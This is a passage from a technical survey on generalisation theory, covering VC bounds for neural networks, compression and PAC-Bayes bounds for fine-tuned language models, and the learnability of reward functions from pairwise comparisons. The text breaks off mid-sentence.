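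In linear models with more features than examples, for instance, many settings of the weights fit the data exactly. When started from zero, gradient descent, the usual training method, converges to the one with the smallest weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues also discuss double descent, which Mikhail Belkin and others described in 2019. As a class gets larger, test error first falls and then rises, as classical theory suggests. Once the class is large enough to fit the training data perfectly, test error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

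Some researchers do not find this very mysterious. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that much simpler models also show double descent and can also fit their training data perfectly without generalizing poorly. It recommends combining a flexible model class with a mild preference for simple functions, and argues that PAC-Bayes and related bounds already explain why this approach works. In support of the first claim, Belkin and colleagues found the same behavior in kernel machines, which are linear models with a very large set of features, and in ensembles of decision trees. Other researchers noticed that such effects had appeared in the literature decades earlier.

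Sterkenburg and colleagues object to the appeal to simplicity. The classical argument was about the capacity of a class of functions, but in the newer explanations, individual functions count as simple because they have small weights or short descriptions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no robust theorem that connects such properties with low true error. They conclude that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption about the world look like a familiar rule of method.

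PAC-Bayes bounds only partly address this objection. They are tighter for functions that were probable under a prior fixed before anyone saw the data, but the theorem does not specify which prior to use, just as VC theory does not specify how to order the nested classes.

### A dispute among alignment researchers

The same question divides AI alignment researchers, who want to know what a trained system will do in untested cases. In *VC Theory Overview*, the alignment researcher Joar Skalse argues that VC theory does apply to neural networks, contrary to a common view. A network trained for long enough fits its sample, so the upper and lower bounds both hold for it. The bounds are large because they cover the worst combination of target function and distribution. They are tight for that worst case, since one can construct a target that a network could express but would need a huge sample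 to learn. The random labels of Zhang and colleagues come close to such a target.

For the same reason, the theory can't distinguish between training methods. If an adversary chooses the target, preferring some functions that fit the sample over others doesn't help, and every method that fits the sample needs roughly the same amount of data. Skalse proposes putting a prior over targets, so that those that never come up in reality count for little. A learner would then have to do well with high probability over both the targets and the samples. One could also assume that the target almost always lies in some part of the class with a much lower VC dimension. Skalse knew of no work that had done this.

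Researchers who use singular learning theory think a worst case over the whole class is the wrong thing to study. The theory, largely due to the statistician Sumio Watanabe, deals with models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all settings and updates it on the data. The learner ends up favouring functions that fit well and occupy a large volume in the space of weights. When the number of examples m is large, its expected error, measured as excess logarithmic loss, is about λ/m. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, depends on both the network and the true distribution. It equals half the number of weights in ordinary statistical models but can be much smaller in neural networks. The formula estimates the error itself, whereas VC theory gives only an upper limit.

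The VC dimension depends only on which functions a network can compute, so redundant weight settings that give the same function don't increase it. Some people argue for this approach on the grounds that counting redundant weights exaggerates a network's complexity, but that criticism applies to some older statistical formulas and not to VC theory. The approach also has gaps. It isn't clear how closely gradient descent, which is used in practical training, resembles the Bayesian learner. Nobody knows the true distribution, and why λ should be small for natural data remains an open question.

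Both sides of the dispute accept the VC theorems as correct, and neither thinks a bound for the whole class explains why networks generalise. Both want an account that includes which targets occur in practice and which functions training tends to produce. Skalse would add this information as a prior over targets, while singular learning theory includes it through the true distribution and the geometry of the weights. Most results on both sides concern new cases from the same source as the training data, although singular learning theorists hope eventually to predict how behaviour changes when the source changes.

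Skalse concludes that alignment requires understanding generalisation and the preferences built into training, and that VC theory doesn't provide this understanding for neural networks. Two networks can agree with people on every reply that people have judged and still score other replies differently. A VC bound treats all functions that fit the data alike, so we can't use it to predict which of these networks training will produce.

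## Compression bounds that give usable numbers for language models

A VC bound allows the same gap between training error and true error for every function in a class, so the gap has to be wide enough for the functions that fit noise. A compression bound sets the gap for each function by the number of bits needed to describe it, so a function with a short description gets a narrow gap even if it belongs to an enormous class. For some language models fine-tuned with very small updates, compression bounds guarantee an accuracy within about ten percentage points of the measured accuracy.

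### Unequal shares of the failure probability

The bound for finite classes divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among the functions, but the shares don't have to be equal. Structural risk minimisation gives each class its own share, and we can go further and give each function h its own share P(h)δ, as long as the numbers P(h) sum to at most 1. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a function's true error exceeds its sample error by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). Setting this equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives

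t = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function's true error is at most its sample error plus its own t. The numbers P(h) are called a prior, but they don't have to reflect anyone's beliefs about how likely each function is to be right. If all the shares are equal, ln(1/P(h)) is ln|H| and the bound reduces to the finite-class bound.

A code is a convenient source of shares. Suppose we write each function as a string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If we produce bits by tossing a coin, a particular string of C bits comes up with probability 2^(−C), and at most one of the strings can come up first. These probabilities therefore sum to at most 1 (the Kraft inequality), so we can use them as the prior. The penalty for a function with a description of C bits is then

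√( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

With 10,000 labelled messages and 95% confidence, a forum filter that takes 100 bits to describe has a penalty of 6.0 percentage points, and one that takes 1,000 bits has a penalty of 18.7. The penalty depends mainly on C/m, the number of bits per labelled example. If the filter makes no mistakes on the sample, the bound has no square root, as in other realisable bounds. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) then gives a true error of at most (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, which is 0.7% for the 100-bit filter.

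Ideally, C would be the length of the shortest program that produces the function, but no algorithm can compute that length in general. The size of any file from which a fixed program can rebuild the function is a valid upper limit on it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses the size of such a file for C and adds 2 ln C to the numerator, because an ordinary file doesn't mark its own end and the code must also state the file's length.

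These are the simplest PAC-Bayes bounds. The general form covers a learner that draws a function at random from some distribution for each prediction. It replaces ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far that distribution is from the prior. When the learner always uses the same function h, the divergence equals ln(1/P(h)).

### Fixing the prior and searching freely

The forum's owners have to choose the code before they see the messages, just as they have to fix the order of the classes in structural risk minimisation beforehand. Otherwise they could give the shortest name to whichever filter happened to fit the sample.

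The program that rebuilds the function can include a language model with billions of weights, in which case only the changes made by fine-tuning count towards C. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, point out that this base model must be independent of the sample but need not be independent of the source the sample came from. For example, it may have been trained on other forum messages, as long as it wasn't trained on the ones in the sample.

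A short description is therefore weak evidence that a function is simple in itself. An update of a few thousand bits specifies the function only in combination with the base model, and the same behaviour might take millions of bits to describe with a different base model. Description length here depends on the base model, as other measures of description length depend on the choice of language.

All the individual bounds hold together on 95% of samples. On those samples, the way the owners searched for their filter affects its bound only through the final file, whether they used reinforcement learning, trial and error on the same messages or imitation of a much larger model. If they try K set-ups and keep the best, the file has to record which one they kept. This takes log₂K bits, rounded up, so choosing among a thousand set-ups adds ten bits.

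### Earlier bounds for neural networks

In 2001, Langford and Caruana computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with only two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) extended the method to networks with millions of weights trained on tens of thousands of examples. They trained the network to minimise the bound itself, which produced a network with random weights. Lotfi and colleagues then obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They treated whole documents as the independent draws and restricted training to a small set of directions, so that models with over 800 million weights had short descriptions. A follow-up by Lotfi and others, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), reported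 that the models with non-vacuous bounds wrote ungrammatical text. It counted individual tokens as data points instead and obtained bounds for models with 70 billion weights.

### Sampled answers as a function of fixed noise

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts problems, a program checks each answer, and training makes successful answers more likely. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) derived what they describe as the first non-vacuous bounds for billion-parameter models trained this way. Their bounds are lower limits on accuracy, the average chance that the model passes the check on a new problem.

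The earlier bounds don't apply directly because a language model's answers are random. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Its expected reward on a prompt is an average over too many possible replies to list. The probabilities of these replies change when the weights change, but the proof compares all the functions in the class on the same random draws.

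Zhu and colleagues solve this with the standard Gumbel-max trick. We add an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. If the model samples at a temperature other than 1, we first divide the scores by the temperature. This method picks each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" a probability of 30%, then "yes" has the higher total 70% of the time.

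The noise has the same distribution whatever the model's weights are, so we can treat it as drawn in advance, with one number for every token at every position in the reply. The model is then an ordinary function that maps a prompt and its noise to a fixed reply, so the argument with unequal shares applies.

### Prompt error and generation error

Suppose we measure a model's accuracy on m prompts with n sampled replies to each. The result can be too high because the m prompts happen to suit this model better than new ones would, which Zhu and colleagues call the extrinsic error. It can also be too high because the sampled replies were luckier than the model's average on the same prompts, the intrinsic error. The prompt error is an average over m independent draws and the generation error an average over mn, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a much smaller limit for the generation error. With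 half of δ for each, the total penalty is

(1 + 1/√n) × √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

With 64 replies per prompt, the generation error makes the penalty one eighth larger. Sampling more replies can remove only that increase, and the rest of the penalty shrinks only with more prompts or a smaller file.

For example, with the 456,285 prompts in their mathematics dataset, 64 replies to each, an update of 6,000 bits and 95% confidence, the numerator under the square root is about 4,180. Dividing by 912,570 gives 0.00458, whose square root is 0.068, and multiplying by 1.125 gives 0.076. If the model solved 60% of the prompts, its true accuracy would be at least 52.4%.

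The same formula gives no useful bound for a full set of weights. Four billion 16-bit weights take up 64 billion bits, which gives a penalty of about 248, while accuracy can't exceed 1. With this many prompts, the file has to be smaller than about a million bits (130 kilobytes) for the penalty to be below 1, and smaller than about 10,400 bits for it to be below 0.1.

Better compression of the whole model doesn't close this gap. In *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), a model generates candidate training data and a stronger teacher selects which of it the model trains on. The compressed file records only the selections, which are enough to repeat the training. This takes about one bit per weight and gives the tightest bounds so far for pre-training at the billion-parameter scale, where there is far more training data than in the prompt set here. At that rate, a model with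 four billion weights would still take four billion bits, which is thousands of times too many for 456,285 prompts.

### A large teacher and a tiny student

Zhu and colleagues therefore describe only the change from a fixed base model, Qwen3.5-4B, which has about four billion weights. Searching for this change does not add to the length of its description, so they first learn with a large update and then copy the result into a small one.

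They first train a teacher with RLVR using LoRA, a common fine-tuning technique that freezes the model's weight matrices and adds to each the product of two thin trainable matrices. The teacher's update is much too large for a useful bound, but its size doesn't affect the bound because they certify a different model.

The student starts from the same base model and uses TinyLoRA, a far smaller kind of update. TinyLoRA takes the main directions of each frozen matrix, combines them through fixed random matrices, and trains only the coefficients. The random matrices come from a seed chosen in advance, so they add nothing to the file. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues introduced the technique in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026). They changed only 13 numbers to train a model with eight billion weights to 91% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zhu and colleagues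 train 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total.

The student learns by on-policy distillation, in which it generates its own replies and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. This provides information about every token, rather than the single reward per reply that the checking program gives. On mathematics, distillation gave training rewards 10% higher than applying RLVR directly to the tiny update for the same number of steps.

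Finally, they round each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values. The file contains the five values (80 bits), the number of values chosen (4 bits), and a compressed list of the value assigned to each number. The list is shorter when some values are much more common than others. In the programming student, over 80% of the numbers are rounded to a single value near zero.

### Results in four domains

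The four datasets cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and Text-to-SQL (translating questions into database queries). The measured accuracy comes from 4,096 prompts drawn at random from each dataset, with 64 replies per prompt. Subsampling adds a further penalty of 2.2 points. The table applies the paper's formula to the file sizes reported in the paper.

| Domain | Prompts | File size (bits) | Penalty for file size (points) | Total with subsampling (points) |
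|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

These totals agree with the published result that the bounds are 6 to 11 points below the accuracy of the fine-tuned students. The bounds are also 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the base model, so in all four domains the improvement from training can't be just memorisation of the sample. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, with updates on average 14,796 times more compressible.

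The largest improvement was in Text-to-SQL, where the base model's accuracy was only 4%. The environment requires the final query to appear between particular tags, so some of the gain may come from learning the format. That counts as much towards the bound as learning to write better queries.

Zhu and colleagues also tested which parts of the method they needed. Without distillation, the bounds were 15 points lower on average. Replacing TinyLoRA with the smallest standard LoRA update made the bounds vacuous for the 4-billion-weight model at every level of rounding. A 2-billion-weight model with standard LoRA did slightly better than guessing, but its bounds were below the accuracy it had before training.

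### Comparison with a held-out test

A held-out test gives a much tighter guarantee with less work. With 4,096 fresh prompts that played no part in training, the one-sided margin at 95% confidence is 1.9 points, regardless of the size of the update. The total penalty for the mathematics student is 10.9 points, and the 2.2 points for subsampling alone exceed the whole margin of a held-out test of the same size.

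Labelled prompts weren't scarce in this case either. Setting aside 4,096 of the mathematics prompts would have used less than 1% of them. Each training run used 12,800 prompts (200 steps of 64), which is under 3% of the dataset. A given run therefore never used most of the prompts counted in the bound, and Zhu and colleagues could have tested the student on some of them. The compression bound adds nothing to such a test for someone who has plenty of labelled prompts and wants to know how accurate one finished model is.

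The case for compression bounds is stronger when labels are scarce, because the same examples can be used for both training and the guarantee. Lamb and colleagues tested this on judges, language models that label another model's replies as safe or unsafe. They fine-tuned five judges on four datasets, using updates as small as 80 bits. On Egida, the smallest dataset with 792 training examples, the compression bounds were up to 27 percentage points tighter than held-out bounds when a very small share of the examples was held out. But the held-out bounds were tighter once about 10% of the examples were set aside, and on Aegis, with 28,984 examples, 1% was enough. The compression bounds on Egida were also loose, allowing error rates of 36% to 40% when the measured test error rates were 14% to 20%.

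Developers can also keep reusing the data without counting the candidates they might have chosen, whereas with a test set they would need that count. But when they do keep count, it is hard to get a tighter bound than a held-out test gives. If they tried 1,000 fixed candidates on 4,096 fresh prompts and kept the best, the margin would be only 3.5 points.

The best reason to compute a compression bound is that it helps explain why a model generalises. A held-out test gives a thousand-bit update and a million-bit update the same margin if they make the same number of mistakes. The mathematics student's update has 7,726 bits for 456,285 prompts, or about one bit for every 59 prompts. That is too small to store the answers, so its success on the sample must come mostly from the base model's existing abilities and from patterns that also hold for new prompts.

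A model with a long description may generalise as well as one with a short description, or better. On BeaverTails, the largest dataset in the study by Lamb and colleagues, judges with standard LoRA updates had test errors of 14% to 15%, yet their compression bounds were vacuous. Judges with the smallest updates had bounds of 17% to 23% but higher test errors, of 16% to 21%, so choosing the judge with the best bound would have meant choosing a less accurate one.

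### Scale, contamination and new distributions

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that deployed models are often orders of magnitude larger than theirs, and that nobody has shown such small updates would preserve accuracy at that scale. The formula doesn't include the size of the base model, so the difficulty is practical. Lamb and colleagues found that update size affected the bounds more than judge size did, but their largest judge had eight billion weights. Their judges had also already been trained to recognise unsafe text, so they may have needed only a small update.

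It is difficult to check whether the base model is independent of the sample. Several of the datasets that Zhu and colleagues use, including NuminaMath and the MMLU exam questions, were public well before Qwen3.5 was released in February 2026. If Qwen3.5 was trained on these questions, the prior wasn't independent of the sample and the guarantee doesn't hold. A held-out test with questions from the same datasets would have the same problem.

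Zhu and colleagues also concede that their bounds apply only if the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the training prompts. They can give a guarantee for a different distribution if they have labelled prompts from it, but this is a held-out test, because the student is fixed before they look at the new prompts and the number of bits drops out of the formula. They tested each student this way on the other three domains. The bound was above the base model's accuracy in nine of the twelve combinations, and training on mathematics helped in every other domain. The student trained on Text-to-SQL did worse at mathematics, with a bound 4 points below the base model's accuracy.

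Their theorem extends to models that act over several turns, provided the environment's responses are either deterministic or a function of noise with a fixed distribution. It doesn't cover live online tools whose behaviour changes over time. Similarly, a judge's guarantee applies only to the replies of one model with fixed settings and a fixed mix of prompts. Lamb and colleagues say that developers who retrain that model or change its system prompt must compute the bound again with labelled replies from the new version.

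## Learning a reward function from comparisons

Developers train most reward models on comparisons, because people usually find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to score each one. The model produces numbers, but the data are choices between two options, so the theory of yes/no functions applies to those choices.

### Comparisons as yes/no questions

*Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) uses a set-up from the economists Pathikrit Basu and Federico Echenique. Each example is a pair of options, x and y, labeled 1 if the person chooses x and 0 if they choose y. A reward function r labels a pair 1 if r(x) is greater than r(y) and 0 otherwise. The true error of r is the probability that it disagrees with the person about a new pair. A class of reward functions shatters a set of pairs if, for every possible way of labeling the set, some function in the class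 gives those labels.

Two reward functions that rank the options the same way count as one function here, so doubling every reward makes no difference. If people only compare replies to the same prompt, we can also add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing any label.

The pairs must be independent draws from one source. If someone ranks five replies to a prompt, the ranking gives ten comparisons, but they are not independent, because placing A above B and B above C also places A above C.

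### Arbitrary rankings

Suppose there are N outcomes and the class contains every strict ranking of them. We draw a dot for each outcome and a line for each pair in the sample. If some lines form a cycle, such as A–B, B–C and C–A, one possible list of answers puts A above B, B above C and C above A. No ranking agrees with all three answers, so the class can't shatter a set of pairs that contains a cycle.

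We can draw a set of comparisons as a graph, with a dot for each outcome and a line for each comparison. If the graph has no cycles, rankings of the outcomes shatter the set. Given any list of answers, we turn each line into an arrow from the better outcome to the worse. Since there are no cycles, at least one dot has no arrow pointing at it. We rank that outcome first, remove it along with its arrows, and repeat until none are left. This ranking agrees with every answer.

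The largest set without a cycle has N − 1 lines. The N dots start as N separate groups, and each line that doesn't complete a cycle merges two groups, so there can be at most N − 1 such lines. Comparing one outcome with each of the others gives N − 1 lines and no cycle, so the VC dimension is N − 1.

For 100 outcomes, the VC dimension is 99. There are 4,950 pairs, so the dimension would be 4,950 if people could answer each one independently. Requiring the answers to be consistent makes the dimension 50 times smaller.

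This doesn't help with rewards over all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ replies of ten tokens, so the class of all rankings of these replies has VC dimension 10⁵⁰ − 1. The coin-toss argument for lower bounds shows that no method can guarantee a low error on every distribution from fewer than about half that many comparisons. If the replies can have any length, the dimension is infinite and no PAC guarantee exists.

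Suppose we divide all the texts into pairs, with each text in only one pair, and people see only these pairs. If any ranking is possible, we can't infer anything about one pair from the answers for the others. A reward model can therefore score unfamiliar texts accurately only if the class of functions it is chosen from links them to familiar ones, for example through shared features. Developers have to choose these links, but they can test the resulting model on held-out comparisons.

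### Rewards that add up features

A reward is linear in k features if it is a weighted sum of them with fixed weights. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) point out in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* that learning such a reward from comparisons amounts to learning a half-space. The reward of x exceeds that of y exactly when the weighted sum of their feature differences (x minus y) is positive. Each pair therefore becomes a point in k-dimensional space, the vector of those differences, and the reward function labels the point by which side of a flat boundary through the origin it lies on.

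The VC dimension of this class is at most k. Take any k + 1 pairs, with difference vectors v₁, …, v_(k+1). There are more vectors than dimensions, so we can find numbers c₁, …, c_(k+1), not all zero, for which

c₁v₁ + … + c_(k+1)v_(k+1) = 0

We can assume that at least one c is positive, because if none is, we can reverse all the signs. Suppose a person chooses the first option in every pair with a positive c and the second option in every other pair. If a linear reward agreed with these answers, the weighted sum for each v would be positive where c is positive, and zero or negative where c is negative. Multiplying each weighted sum by its c would give no negative numbers and at least one positive number, so the total would be positive. But the vectors, each multiplied by its c, add up to zero, so the total must be zero. No linear reward gives these answers, so the class doesn't shatter the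 k + 1 pairs.

Half-spaces in k dimensions have VC dimension k + 1 in general. Here the VC dimension is k, because any constant term in the reward cancels when we subtract one reward from the other.

With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the one-inclusion-graph method predicts the last answer from the others with an expected error of at most 100/10,000, or 1%. This assumes that some linear reward agrees with every answer the person would give. The method predicts answers but does not necessarily produce a reward function, which a developer needs to train a policy. For linear rewards that fit all 10,000 answers, the explicit bound for the realisable setting guarantees an error of at most about 30% with 95% confidence.

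### Choices over time

Economists have studied classes of this kind because many of their theories describe how people make trade-offs. In a discounted utility model, a plan pays out an amount in each of T periods, and a person multiplies each amount by a discount factor that falls with time. If the factors can fall in any way, the reward is linear in T features, so the VC dimension is at most T.

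Chase and Prasad show that the VC dimension is at least T − 1. Suppose we ask someone, for each period, whether they would rather have $95 then or $100 one period later. We can explain any list of answers by choosing the discount factors one at a time. If the person takes the $95, we make the next factor more than 5% lower, and if they wait, we make it less than 5% lower.

The most common models allow much less freedom. In exponential discounting, the factor for period t is δ^t, where δ is a single number between 0 and 1 (here not a failure probability). The difference in value between two plans is then a polynomial in δ. After we divide out a common factor of δ, its degree is at most T − 1, so it changes sign at most T − 1 times as δ goes from 0 to 1. For n pairs of plans there are at most n(T − 1) sign changes, so the model can produce at most n(T − 1) + 1 different lists of answers. Shattering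 the pairs requires 2^n lists. With 100 periods, the model cannot shatter ten pairs, because it can produce at most 10 × 99 + 1 = 991 lists and would need 1,024. The VC dimension is therefore at most 9, compared with at least 99 when the discount factors can fall in any way.

In general, the dimension grows like the logarithm of T. The thresholded sine waves also have one adjustable number, but their dimension is infinite because a sine wave can change sign any number of times as the frequency rises.

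Chase and Prasad prove that the dimension grows at the same rate for two rival models, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Hyperbolic discounting uses the factor 1/(1 + αt), which allows people to be more impatient between today and tomorrow than between two neighbouring days next year. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds a second parameter, which reduces the value of everything after the first period but hardly affects the dimension.

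### Choices under uncertainty and the testing of theories

In a 2020 paper, Basu and Echenique studied people who choose between acts whose payoffs depend on which of T states of the world occurs. According to Chase and Prasad, Basu and Echenique showed that models with one weight per state, such as the person's subjective probability of that state, have a VC dimension between T − 1 and T + 1.

They also considered max-min expected utility, in which a person has a set of probability distributions in mind and judges each act by its lowest expected payoff under any of them. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning Social Welfare Functions* that the VC dimension of this model is infinite. With three or more states, the acts that such a person would accept rather than receive nothing form a convex set. As with convex sets in the plane, we can arrange any number of acts around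 a circle so that, for any group of them, the person might accept that group and reject the rest.

These dimensions measure how easily a theory of choice can fail a test. If a theory has dimension d, it rules out at least one list of answers to any d + 1 questions. For example, 20 questions have 1,048,576 possible lists of answers, and exponential discounting with 100 periods allows at most 1,981 of them. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would therefore appear to follow the model less than 0.2% of the time. With arbitrary discount factors, a researcher could pick 20 questions for which every list of answers fits the theory, so the experiment could not refute it. For max-min utility, such experiments exist with any number of questions.

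A theory with a high VC dimension can still be refuted by a single well-chosen question. For example, every discounting model fails if someone prefers $90 today to $100 today. Similarly, Popper's dimension and the VC dimension can differ widely. A theory with a low VC dimension can also be false. Chase and Prasad mention that economists criticise exponential discounting because it doesn't match how people behave. The hyperbolic model was meant to fit better, and its dimension grows at the same rate, so any improvement in fit doesn't come from a greater capacity to fit arbitrary answers.

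### Learning what a policy maker values

Pardeshi and colleagues ask whether we can learn a policy maker's idea of fairness from past decisions. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 3 and 0, and another gives each of them 1. Someone who adds up utilities chooses the unequal policy, and someone who cares most about the worst-off person chooses the equal one.

Both rules belong to the family of weighted power means. For n people with utilities u₁, …, u_n and weights w₁, …, w_n that sum to 1, the welfare of a policy is

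( w₁u₁^p + … + w_n u_n^p )^(1/p)

When p = 1, the formula gives the weighted average. As p falls, low utilities count for more. The formula approaches a weighted product as p approaches 0, and the lowest utility in the group as p goes to minus infinity.

If we know the weights and only p is unknown, the VC dimension of comparisons between policies is below 2(log₂n + 1), again because the difference between two policies can change sign only a limited number of times as p varies. If the weights are unknown too, the dimension is at least n − 1 and below 8(n log₂n + 1). For 18 people, the dimension is at most 10 with known weights and between 17 and 608 with unknown weights. Learning how much each person counts can therefore take far more data than learning how much the policy maker cares about equality.

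The minimum rule belongs to this family and is learnable, but max-min utility under uncertainty is not. Pardeshi and colleagues assume we already know each person's utility, whereas the set of distributions in the max-min model is unknown.

| Class | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| All strict rankings of N outcomes | N − 1 |
| Rewards linear in k features | at most k |
| Any falling discount factors over T periods | T − 1 or T |
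| Exponential, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting | grows like log T |
| Max-min expected utility, three or more states | infinite |
| Power means for n people, known weights | grows like log n |
| Power means for n people, unknown weights | between n − 1 and order n log n |

### Noisy answers and the Bradley-Terry model

Real people disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier answers. The usual way to describe this is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person chooses x over y as

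Pr(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

If the rewards are equal, each option has a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the option with the higher reward a probability of 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit the model by choosing the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable. This is the same as minimising the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the reward of the chosen option minus the reward of the other.

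Under this model, even the correct reward function mispredicts some answers, about 27% of them if every pair has a gap of 1. The realisable guarantees no longer apply, and the agnostic ones are much weaker. For 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, the noiseless guarantee was an expected error of 1%, but the Rademacher bound from counting labellings allows the true error to exceed the sample error by about 35 percentage points.

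Pardeshi and colleagues also analyse a simpler kind of noise, in which each answer is reversed with the same probability ρ. The number of comparisons needed then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)². This factor is 4 if a quarter of the answers are reversed and 25 if 40% are.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a single reward function underlies the answers. Suppose a third of people rank three replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A predictor that follows the majority on each pair errs 33% of the time. Any reward function has to go against the majority on at least one pair, so even the best one errs 44% of the time, no matter how many comparisons are collected.

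### Predicting choices and recovering rewards

A reward function can predict every choice between two outcomes and still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose the true rewards of a bad, a fair and an excellent reply are 0, 1 and 1.5, but a learned function gives them 0, 1 and 10. Both functions put the replies in the same order. A policy that always gives fair replies has a true average reward of 1, while one that gives bad and excellent replies equally often averages 0.75, so the first policy is better. The learned function gives them averages of 1 and 5, so it favors the second. To compare policies with uncertain results, we need to know how much the outcomes differ in reward as well as their order.

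Ge and colleagues study the two aims separately for linear rewards. They measure prediction by the probability of getting the order of a new pair wrong. They measure recovery by the distance between the learned and true weights, assuming that the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1.

Without noise, prediction is easy because it is the half-space problem, but recovering the reward function can be impossible. Suppose that in every pair one reply is both more accurate and more polite than the other. Everyone prefers that reply, whatever weights they put on accuracy and politeness. We can then predict every answer for such pairs perfectly, but we cannot learn how people weigh politeness against accuracy, however much data we collect. If people later have to choose between an accurate, rude reply and a polite, inaccurate one, our prediction may well be wrong.

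With Bradley-Terry noise, Ge and colleagues prove that no polynomial number of comparisons is enough for good prediction under every distribution. Their proof uses pairs with almost equal rewards. If the gap is 0.01, people choose the better option 50.25% of the time, and it takes more than 100,000 answers for the majority to be right with 95% confidence. The result depends on counting a prediction as wrong if it differs from the noise-free preference, whereas in standard learning theory the target is the answer people actually give. Under the standard definition, every predictor is wrong about half the time on such pairs, so poor weights hardly affect the error rate, and choosing the worse option loses only 0.01 in reward. Ge and colleagues also show that prediction becomes feasible again if the features are spread out enough that near-ties are uncommon.

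Bradley-Terry noise helps us recover the weights. In the example with accuracy and politeness, noise-free answers are all the same, but noisy answers come in different proportions. If 73% of people prefer one reply to another, the model implies a reward gap of 1, and if 88% do, it implies a gap of 2. We can calculate the weights from enough of these gaps. Banghua Zhu and coauthors showed in 2023 that the error in the weights shrinks in proportion to √((k + ln(1/δ))/m), provided that the feature differences in the data cover every direction. Ge and colleagues extend this to some other noise models.

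This way of recovering the weights relies on the noise having the assumed form. If people compare pieces of code more carefully than they compare poems, their answers about code will be more consistent. The model will then assign larger reward differences to pieces of code, because the comparisons alone can't distinguish careful answers from strong preferences.

Economists have a similar problem with utility functions. They often prove that a theory gives each person a unique utility function and conclude that choices reveal it. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that uniqueness doesn't guarantee recovery from finite data, because a sequence of utility functions can fit larger and larger sets of choices without approaching the function that produced them. The paper also proves that recovery works for many standard theories when the choices involve money, where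 an act that pays more in every state is better. Replies to a prompt have no similar measure by which more is obviously better.

Even when recovery is possible, some parameters are harder to learn than others. Pardeshi and colleagues simulated a policy maker using utility functions that earlier researchers had learned for 18 people involved in a food donation service. With noisy comparisons, the learned weights came closer to the true ones as the sample grew. The learned power p varied more, especially when the true p was negative, probably because changing a negative p had little effect on the loss.

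### Choosing the questions

Developers often choose which pairs to show people, which can make the weights much easier to recover. Ge and colleagues describe a method that works like a binary search. Each question splits the remaining possible weights into two roughly equal parts, and the answer rules out one of them. Without noise, the number of questions grows like k ln(√k/ε), where k is the number of features and ε is the permitted distance from the true weights. For 100 features and an ε of 0.01, this is around a thousand questions. With noise, the method repeats each question and uses the majority answer.

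Chase and Prasad obtain a similar result for exponential discounting. A binary search finds the discount factor to within ε in about log₂(1/ε) questions, regardless of the number of periods.

Both methods require options with specified features. It is easy to offer someone $95 now or $100 later, but much harder to write two replies whose features differ by a specified vector.

### Neural reward models

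The reward models used with language models are usually neural networks, whose rewards aren't linear in their parameters. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the recovery results to nonlinear rewards. Its error bound tends to zero as the number of comparisons grows, while the earlier bound by Zhu and coauthors included a term that does not. The theorem requires that some setting of the parameters gives the true reward, and that the data are informative about every direction in which the parameters could change. Each comparison can be informative about only one direction, so the theorem applies only when there are at least as many comparisons as parameters. A reward model with a billion weights would need at least a billion comparisons.

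Predicting choices doesn't require us to identify the weights. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, give a bound based on Rademacher complexity for reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. They work on simulated robot control, where people compare short clips of movement. To save human effort, they use a learned simulator to generate more pairs of clips and let the reward model label these itself, keeping only the pairs on which it is confident and several copies of it agree. With probability 1 − δ, every reward function in the class satisfies

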